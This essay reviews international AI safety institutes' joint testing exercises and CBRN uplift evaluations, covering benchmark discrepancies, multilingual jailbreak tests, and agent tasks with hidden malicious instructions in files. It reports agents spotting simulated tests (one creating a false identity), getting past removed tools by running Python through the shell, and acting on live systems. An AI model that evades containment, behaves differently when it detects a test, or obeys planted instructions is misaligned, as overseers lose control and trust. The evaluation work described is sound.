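For the first exercise, the institutes chose public benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy, because they wanted to learn how to run a test together. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

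The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 6.5 points to 1.6. Singapore and the US had used the same eight examples, so agreeing on the benchmark and the prompts would not have prevented the error, and the teams needed each other's logs to find it.

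The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions. The score is F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gave.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
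| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The UK's figure is closer to what a user would get with little effort, and the US figure is closer to the model's best, so none of these scores is a mistake. The US team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the exercise cannot show how much each change contributed. For a misuse test, the higher figure is usually more relevant because a determined attacker would also work on the prompts.

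Only the US team ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team used English examples of step-by-step reasoning for every language, which may account for part of the difference.

### The second exercise, February 2025

The second exercise examined whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Some languages had only part of the set. A third model judged whether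 each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its verdicts and overruled those they disagreed with.

Human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. On privacy prompts, however, English answers scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other, so a tester could not assume that English was always the safest language.

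The automated judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in some others. Its most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning and went on to provide harmful content.

In Japan's figures, people judged 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, while the judge flagged only 41. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, people found 30 unacceptable answers and the judge flagged 11. The judge therefore missed 49% of one model's unacceptable answers and 63% of the other's, so no single adjustment would correct both scores. Kenya's reviewers also found that the judge rejected some Kiswahili answers that people considered acceptable.

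Translation changed some of the tests. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound less harmful. In another Malay prompt, the translator changed "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it did not recognise an English word. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the model's safeguards work in Malay.

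Reviewers also marked many answers to Telugu prompts as harmless because the answers were off-topic. One model answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. A model that handles Telugu too poorly to answer a dangerous request may appear safe until its developer improves its Telugu.

The cybersecurity part was simpler to organise. The UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a private French benchmark, with ten attempts at each task. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this shortened the review and meant they didn't have to reconcile their methods afterwards, which they had done in November.

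### The third exercise, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, so reviewers had to judge actions as well as final answers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the user had left out a detail the agent needed to act safely.

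Model A passed an average of 46% of tasks (33% to 57% across languages), and Model B passed 23% (14% to 35%). These rates are far below those for conversations in February, but the institutes had changed the models, subjects and tasks, and the rules for passing also differed. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because of execution errors, so a low pass rate reflects both dangerous behaviour and incompetence.

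Each result came from a single run. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, even if the tasks are a fair sample of the subject. Many differences between languages are too small to interpret.

The institutes had learned from the previous exercise. In February the Japanese reviewers could see the automated judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. In July Singapore kept the automated verdicts separate from the human ones and used two judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement with people of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. In one case a judge classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

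France and South Korea tried variations. The original instructions asked the judge to identify the type of task, although the testers already knew it. France removed this step and added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, which would help separate incompetence from caution. South Korea tested six other models and found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. The one exception, in the fraud tasks, may have been due to mistakes by the judge.

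### Settings, attempts and faulty environments

The cybersecurity half of the July exercise was closer to a controlled experiment, because the testers began with the same settings and changed one at a time. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models, E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode. The US did not take part, although the others used its version of Cybench.

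The choice of benchmark made the largest difference. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. Two institutes reporting a "cybersecurity score" for the same model could therefore publish figures more than 50 points apart without either making an error.

When testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. Model F had other settings that restricted it to more likely words, which may explain the difference. A rule that fixed only temperature would therefore not have made the two models' conditions equal. UK AISI's summary of the exercise mixes up the two models on this point, but readers can find the error because the participants also published the full analysis.

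Changes to the prompt had no clear effect in this exercise, whereas the US team's prompts had probably helped it to score more than nine points above the UK on SQuAD 2.0. Testers also doubled the limit on the text an agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but this led to almost no additional successes. Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was often repeating itself. Raising the limit may make more difference for stronger models. NAAIMES refers evaluators to other work by UK AISI in which higher limits did raise success rates on cybersecurity tasks.

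Repeated attempts reduced the uncertainty in the scores up to about the fifth attempt, after which more added little. But the number of attempts matters much more if one success is enough to count a task as solved. Across ten attempts, Model F both solved and failed 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did the same on 39. The score on about half of the benchmark would therefore depend on whether one success is enough.

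Some attempts failed because of faults in the tasks. One task told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that agents could not download, although testers could open it in an ordinary browser. Seah and colleagues used a keyword search and found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The faults did not necessarily cause all of these failures, since a more capable agent might have found a way around many of them. Even so, an institute should check that its tasks are solvable before it reports that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

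### How far the guidance settles these problems

The July 2026 guidance addresses several problems that the exercises exposed. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria and graders when they compare models, but lets them vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Under this rule, the three teams should have extracted GSM8K answers in the same way in 2024. The US could still have written more detailed prompts for SQuAD 2.0, provided it reported them and the others did not treat its score as directly comparable.

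Evaluators who refine their prompts should also keep some questions aside for the final test. Otherwise they may choose a prompt that happens to suit the questions they refined it on, and overestimate the model. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for refinement and 20% to 30% for the reported result, though it notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. A set of 156 tasks would leave 31 to 47 for the final score, with a margin of error of roughly 14 to 18 points if the model scored near 50%. CBRN testers could often have too few questions, because specialists have to write them and institutes cannot publish them to attract more contributors.

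The guidance recommends checking a representative sample of automated judges' verdicts against human verdicts. It sets no limit on acceptable disagreement, so one institute could accept a judge that another would reject. It also does not fix the number of attempts or the temperature. A single value would have suited Models E and F poorly, which supports leaving these decisions to evaluators. But the institutes would need to agree on values, or at least on how to choose them, before they could treat each other's scores as equivalent.

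### Containment during tests

Agents can affect any system they can reach, including systems outside the test. Models under test acted on live systems several times in 2026, including during UK AISI's tests in July. An institute with weak containment could therefore harm a company or public service in another country, which gives governments a reason to agree on common safety rules for testing.

Singapore avoided this danger in the fraud exercise by giving agents only simulated tools, so no real money moved when an agent "sent" it. But some agents appeared to notice that the tools were fake. In English alone, Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. In one, an agent created a false identity and advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test, so very artificial containment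 can make the results less informative.

The cybersecurity tests showed that restricting an agent's list of permitted tools does not reliably restrict what it can do. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead, because Python was still installed. When testers removed the command-line tool, agents also ran command-line commands through Python. An institute that wants to stop an agent from doing something has to block it in the surrounding computer system.

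Containment also affects scores. NAAIMES recommends isolating the test environment and switching off internet access unless a task needs it, partly so that models can't look up the answers. In the July 2025 exercise, agents had trouble reaching the internet in nearly all of about 40 hard Intercode tasks. If one institute blocked the connection and another allowed it, they would be running different tests. The guidance leaves the details of isolating agents to other documents. A common rule could specify which systems an agent may reach, who monitors it, when they must stop the run, and whom they must tell if it gets out.

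### Who is missing, and who controls access

The Network's membership is its most obvious weakness as a leader of international testing. China does not belong, Kenya is the only African member, and no member comes from South Asia or Latin America. These gaps affected the exercises. Canada's institute handled Telugu, a language of southern India, with one native speaker to check the answers, and Australia handled Mandarin. Canada also wrote Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

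Supporters can reply that a small group can usefully develop methods, provided others can examine and approve them later. Singapore put the prompts and measures from the second exercise in a public repository, where non-members can rerun them and look for mistakes. Its sponsorship of Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 also shows how an institute's method can be put to a wider vote. This answers much of the objection, but countries that join at the voting stage have less influence over the testers' choice of risks.

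Poorer countries also have fewer resources for testing. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, reviewed the Kiswahili answers and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results, but richer members ran the cybersecurity tests. Governments can use outside experts, as Australia did for the same exercise with researchers from five organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Many poorer countries have fewer such organisations, and NAAIMES treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. Money for computing and staff would probably help these countries more than attending meetings.

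China's absence is harder to remedy because governments may regard test results as security information. Scientific contact continues, however. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from an international exchange on AI safety research in May, names people from Fudan University, Huawei and Zhejiang University, as well as one from Japan's institute. The US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, also have a working group. These contacts could help with general methods, and a shared vocabulary, such as the glossary proposed at ITU, might be easier to start with than joint tests. But discussing research priorities requires much less trust than exchanging code and logs, which participants in the first exercise had to do to explain a difference in school mathematics scores.

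Getting access to developers' models is another obstacle. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and the third added some that companies offered only as a service. The institutes have therefore shown that they can test available models together, but not that several of them can obtain the same unreleased model with its safeguards off. Where access is voluntary, a company can also limit how long testers have and what they may publish, and an institute that depends on that access may hesitate to criticise the company. The EU is in a stronger position because its AI Act lets the Commission request access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. ITU, ISO and IEC would have even less access than the institutes, so this obstacle is a better argument for legal powers to obtain access than for letting standards bodies lead.

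Even with full access, the institutes would not be enough for CBRN testing. The second exercise's organisers named chemical and biological capabilities among the reasons for international work, yet none of the three exercises included a CBRN task. Some governments may do this work in classified settings, where other members would see little of it. Reviewers could recognise the automated judge's mistakes in fraud cases because most adults understand what it means to steal from a bank account, but without specialist training they could not have caught similar mistakes about a toxic chemical.

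## The case for bringing domain agencies into CBRN evaluations

CBRN evaluations need people who understand the hazard at almost every stage, including long before grading. Some people therefore want to involve domain agencies, which are international bodies with expertise and a mandate in one hazard, such as the IAEA and the OPCW. But AI developers can also recruit specialists, so supporters have to explain what the agencies would add.

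### From threat model to decision

Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran one of the largest CBRN evaluations so far, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026). They asked 527 people without specialist training to write plans for hypothetical attacks. Some used an unnamed pre-release model, while others had only a search engine.

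The evaluation began with a threat model that gave participants the hazard, the target, the budget and a one-page biography of the attacker. In three of the four fields, the attacker worked alone with $7,500. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to obtain nuclear material and move it across a border. The evaluation found no nuclear uplift, but it tested only smuggling, not weapon design. A computer scientist could run this test without knowing whether smuggling was the right scenario. Nuclear security specialists are much better placed to judge that, because it depends on which routes to a nuclear weapon are realistic for a small group.

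Evaluators cannot ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use written plans or harmless stand-ins. These are informative only if they are difficult in the same places as the real work. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of a dialogue between Chinese, American and other experts, warns against laboratory checks that could create something dangerous and suggests developing safe proxy experiments. But an AI tester could easily choose a proxy that is safe because it leaves out the hardest part of the real work.

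The baseline depends on who the participants are and what they can use. Amazon's chemistry participants had completed at least one college-level chemistry course but not a degree, and its nuclear group had no minimum. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that evaluations of the risk from more skilled attackers also compare the model with specialist textbooks. That comparison requires someone who knows what the textbooks contain and whether a reader with one chemistry course could follow them.

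Some developers use another AI model as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3. Such a comparison can show whether Beam would add to the help already available. But if both models gave novices the same large amount of help, the measured difference would be zero.

Amazon recruited 67 specialists to grade the plans. Technical experts judged the science, while experts on terrorism, policing or military operations judged whether the attacker could carry out the plan without being caught. At least two experts of each kind scored every plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Another expert joined if two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Computer scientists can organise this process and calculate how often the graders agree, but they cannot tell whether the graders are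 right, because a clear and detailed plan can still contain a single error that would make it fail.

Amazon decided in advance to count uplift as material if the improvement on any measure was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale. This had to hold both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met the rule. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of existing plans by an amount close to the threshold, so a slightly different rule could have produced a second positive finding. Statistical tests can show that an improvement is unlikely to be chance, but deciding whether 10% of a scale is a serious increase in danger requires knowledge of the hazard.

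The last stage is the decision. Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filter. When it repeated the tests, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Such measures can also block legitimate work. In May 2026 a scientist used an Anthropic model to prepare a grant application on a mosquito-borne virus, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Such research can help with vaccines or make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body and blocked it, but the company says it cannot always tell weapons research from medical research.

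### A path with one scarce step

Much can depend on the threat model. Suppose a novice has to complete three independent steps to cause harm, with success chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

| Help from the AI model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole path | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2% | – |
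| Perfect help on steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 5 times |
| Perfect help on step 3 only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 20% | 100 times |
| Perfect help on all steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 500 times |

A test that covered only the first two steps could find at most a fivefold increase and would miss most of the possible uplift. Testers might leave out the third step without noticing. The first two may be easy to turn into written questions, while the third may require a manual skill that few people write about, or a controlled substance such as nuclear material.

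A high benchmark score could also exaggerate the danger. If no AI model can help with the third step, perfect answers on the other two raise the chance of success only from 0.2% to 1%. The result also depends on the expert's estimate of a novice's chance at the third step. If the real chance were 0.1, a novice would succeed 2% of the time unaided, and perfect help could multiply that by only 50. More questions about the first two steps would not reveal the real chance at the third.

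Common thresholds have the same problem. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage. In the example, a model that raised the chance of success at the first step from 0.5 to 0.8 would cross this threshold, although the whole path would be only 1.6 times as likely to succeed. Raising the chance at the third step from 0.01 to 0.2 would make the whole path 20 times as likely to succeed, but the model would stay below the threshold.

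As an alternative, the same paper proposes testing whether the model takes a novice at least halfway to expert performance, with a gain of at least 10 percentage points. If experts succeeded at the third step 30% of the time, a novice who rose from 1% to 20% would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. This rule works better here, but it requires knowing how experts perform at each step.

### Knowledge tests, agent tasks and trials with people

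| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Whether the model knows the science and can find errors in written procedures | Whether a novice would ask the right questions and could use the answers |
| Agent task | Whether the model can do digital work by itself, such as analysing data with specialist software | Physical work |
| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with the model | Whether the plans would work |
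| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete harmless stand-in tasks more often with the model | Steps outside the laboratory, and any hazard the stand-in does not resemble |

A model that does well on knowledge tests does not necessarily provide uplift. In Amazon's study, experts rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans as expert-level or better, but the model provided material uplift in only one of these fields. Expert-level answers may add little if people can find adequate instructions elsewhere, or if they lack something other than instructions.

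Agent tasks are better suited to testing a model that acts for its user. INHR recommends testing AI models together with the robots and other tools they may be connected to, because testing a model alone could miss what the combination can do. Computer scientists can build agent tasks and often score them automatically, but they may need a chemist or biologist to tell them whether success on the computer would matter in a laboratory.

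Planning trials measure what people do with the model's help, but nobody carries out the plans. Amazon's experts estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, which nobody could safely check. Reflection's experts looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need, and the company concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help in biology. It also acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Finding no difference in such a sample is weak evidence that none exists.

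AI assistance can help novices much more with digital work than with physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI assistance were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. It contrasts this with a laboratory trial in which AI assistance made no significant difference to whether novices completed their tasks.

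### What the 2026 laboratory trial found

That trial is the largest public one of its kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

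Over eight weeks in mid-2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

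The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference well within what chance could produce. Success was also much rarer than expected.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
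| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI assistance had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

After the trial, the researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes a lower chance of success, no effect and a more than twofold improvement. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), not the 2.7 that comes from multiplying 1.4 across three tasks, possibly because the same people tended to do well on several tasks.

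Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. On cell culture, which involves keeping living cells healthy over several days, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants had to select genetic material and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text does.

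The trial supports testing with people but complicates the argument for relying on specialists. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Other tasks proved much harder than consultation and pilot tests had suggested. Evaluators need specialists to propose which steps few people can do, but they also need to test those proposals on novices.

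The result does not put an upper limit on what models released in 2026 can do. Most of the trial's participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for roughly the last two weeks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic believes Opus 4 could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that its newer models can handle far more complex scientific tasks. People may also have become better at using AI since the trial. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst case.

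Some of the obstacles may remain, however. A newer model might choose the right reagents more often without improving its user's manual skill. The trial provides a baseline of 6.6% for this set of tasks and a method that others could repeat with current models. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If either is the main obstacle to making a particular weapon, even a precise result would be weak evidence about the whole process. The researchers split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so a participant who passed all five might still have been unable to run the complete project.

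### How two developers set their thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company gives two main reasons for deciding against CB-2: Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several weaknesses that had led Anthropic to the same conclusion about that model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise.

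The two judgements require different evidence. A developer can treat CB-1 as reached to be cautious, without proving that anyone could make a weapon with the model. To decide that CB-2 has not been reached, the developer has to trust that the tests would have revealed the capability. Because the company compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, any mistake in its earlier judgement could carry over to the new one.

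Amazon's approach is quite different.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon, unnamed pre-release model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Chemical and biological | All four, tested separately |
| Main question | Can the model help make known weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2)? | Do non-experts write better attack plans with the model? |
| How the company decides | Judgement across a range of evaluations | Statistical significance and a gain of at least 10% of the scale |
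| Result | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| Response | Expanded biological safeguards | Further training, an updated filter and a new test |

Neither company's result can be converted into the other's. Amazon found no material uplift in biology, but this does not show that its model is below CB-1, since an improvement too small for Amazon's rule might still concern Anthropic. A company that applied only the two CB thresholds would not have looked for the radiological uplift that Amazon found.

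Models with the same label can also have different safeguards. Anthropic treats both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it released Sonnet 5.5 with the protections it uses for Claude Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has the expanded biological safeguards from Claude Fable 5. There may be good technical reasons for this, but a government that knew only that both models were "CB-1" would not know how well either was protected.

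Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. Revising a threshold is reasonable when the old one no longer fits the evidence. But when a company sets the threshold for a model it plans to release, outsiders will want to know whether the model would have crossed the old one.

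### Who can check these judgements

Some outsiders already test models before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's external evaluators. Their work gives the company a second opinion, but they need its permission to run the tests. Government institutes can sometimes get similar access.

Outside groups have to rely on what an AI company publishes. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1. According to the review, the assessment focused on whether the model could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers and depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 evaluation introduced after May 2026. An outside group can identify such gaps, but it cannot regrade answers that the company has withheld for safety reasons.

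Published reports also omit details that have little to do with secrecy. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Its developers found no model report that met all its criteria. A company could usually publish its participants' level of training, the number of graders and the decision rule without revealing dangerous information.

A domain agency could check more than an outside reader and would need less access than a full testing institute. Its specialists could review the threat model before the test and regrade a sample of answers in a secure room afterwards, without having to run the AI model themselves. This review could reveal that the evaluators had omitted a scarce step or that their graders had been too lenient, but it would still depend on the company providing a fair sample.

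Outside experts may not agree with one another. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two expert reports on AI and biological misuse. The US National Academies focused on specialised biological design tools and conveyed less urgency, while RAND examined general-purpose models and warned that they were approaching expert performance. Both agreed that current AI could not carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat. They differed largely because they examined different tools, so an agency would have to publish the scope of its evaluation along with its conclusion.

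### Proposals for shared CBRN tests

Several published proposals point towards shared CBRN tests but differ in how much they would require of international bodies. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want domain experts to work with AI safety institutes on threat models, benchmarks and evaluation standards continuously, because they consider one-off consultations insufficient. They cite two models: the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which assesses how new chemistry could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. They suggest building similar structures inside the institutes, which is more modest than having the OPCW write a benchmark itself. They also suggest pairing the institutes with national security agencies, which could contribute classified knowledge.

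An unusually broad group of fourteen organisations endorsed INHR's recommendations, including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and groups from India and Guinea. INHR recommends that governments develop and share best practices for standardised safety evaluations, starting with biological capabilities that could cause harm worldwide. It also proposes a mechanism to give members of the Biological Weapons Convention expert advice on AI. However, the endorsers are not governments, and the recommendations leave the testing itself to national authorities and companies.

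Raman and colleagues focus on thresholds, which they want developers, governments and others to set together. They propose a margin of safety, so that a model triggers action before it gives novices expert-level ability. Their 25-point figure could be a starting point for negotiation, though judging by the three-step example, specialists would then have to adjust it for each hazard and step.

Domain specialists and AI institutes could build a joint benchmark. The specialists would describe the relevant steps, without publishing the sensitive ones, and decide which steps need a test. The institutes would build the tasks and run the models, and both groups would agree on the baseline and grading rules. Each of the four hazards would need a separate version, since Amazon's results differed by field, with the least uplift in biology.

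### Whether developers could hire the same experts

If a developer only wants to improve its own tests, hiring experts directly is probably better than working through an international agency. A company can hire people faster than an intergovernmental body can agree on a mandate, and it can show them an unreleased model immediately. Amazon, for example, assembled 67 specialists without an international agency.

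The arrangement is less convincing when other people have to rely on the result. Everyone who wrote Amazon's paper worked for Amazon or Nemesys Insights, and Amazon decided what to do about the findings. This does not make the study wrong, and the company did publish an unfavourable result about radiological risk. But a government deciding whether to accept the model would be relying on a process in which the seller chose the scenarios, graders and threshold. An agency's specialists would instead answer to its member states. Those states have their own political interests, so the agency would also need published conflict-of-interest rules and a way to record disagreement.

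Hiring the same experts would not make developers consistent either. A chemist grading for two companies could reach different results if each gave her a different scenario and scoring guide. Raman and colleagues describe how, in early 2025, Google expressed all of its CBRN thresholds in terms of biological attacks, while OpenAI used several levels of risk for CBRN as a whole. Özcan and colleagues give an example of what can follow. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high CBRN risk, while DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model with few restrictions, although an updated R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure CBRN risk, so the scores do not show that R1 was more dangerous, and without a common test nobody could tell whether it was.

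An agency could make grading more consistent without taking over the evaluations. It could send the same set of harmless sample answers to every developer's graders and compare their scores, as in the OPCW's proficiency tests for chemical laboratories. The comparison would show which developers' graders were unusually lenient before they assessed a new model. Developers would not have to share their models or confidential questions.

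Developers' experts may also know little about conditions in other countries. Hong and colleagues recruited participants from the Boston area and gave them a fully equipped laboratory. In another country, a novice might find useful textbooks only in a foreign language but face weaker controls on a dangerous material. Both differences change the baseline, and weaker controls could change which step is the main obstacle. The Network's exercises showed that models' safeguards can vary by language. A company could hire local experts in a few large markets, but it has little commercial reason to do so in every country where someone might misuse its model.

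The member states of the OPCW and the IAEA could nominate specialists who know these local conditions. Wide membership also creates a risk, because a government that wanted such weapons could use a detailed list of scarce steps and the AI models that help with them. The agencies would probably have to limit the confidential tasks to a small group of vetted specialists and give other members only the method and the results.

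## The case for keeping CBRN tests within national governments

Supporters of national control agree that CBRN tests need weapons specialists, but they want those specialists to work inside governments that already guard weapons knowledge. Much of the best information about how a small group might build a weapon comes from intelligence reports and past weapons programmes, and governments keep it secret. An international secretariat recruits staff from many countries and answers to all its members, so a government that shared a threat model with it could be informing the state it was worried about. Even INHR's recommendations, which Chinese and Russian institutions endorsed, left the testing to national authorities and companies.

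The test materials are also information hazards, because true information in them could help someone cause harm. The questions show which steps specialists consider difficult, and the reference answers can amount to instructions. A grading guide may be even more useful to an attacker, since it explains how to tell a workable plan from one that only looks convincing.

Publishing test results can cause harm by drawing attackers' attention to a capability or to the model that has it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, discusses these "attention hazards" together with information hazards. Its examples of dangerous disclosures include detailed advice on acquiring weapons, help with critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens.

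### National testing in the United States and Britain

In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was already working with Anthropic to test whether the company's models would reveal sensitive nuclear information. A senior NNSA official described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" for this work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic's similar view that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

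Anthropic and NNSA later built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, and the partners validated the classifier with more than 300 artificial prompts. NNSA then checked the classifier's labels. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. By August 2025 it was using the classifier on conversations with Claude, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

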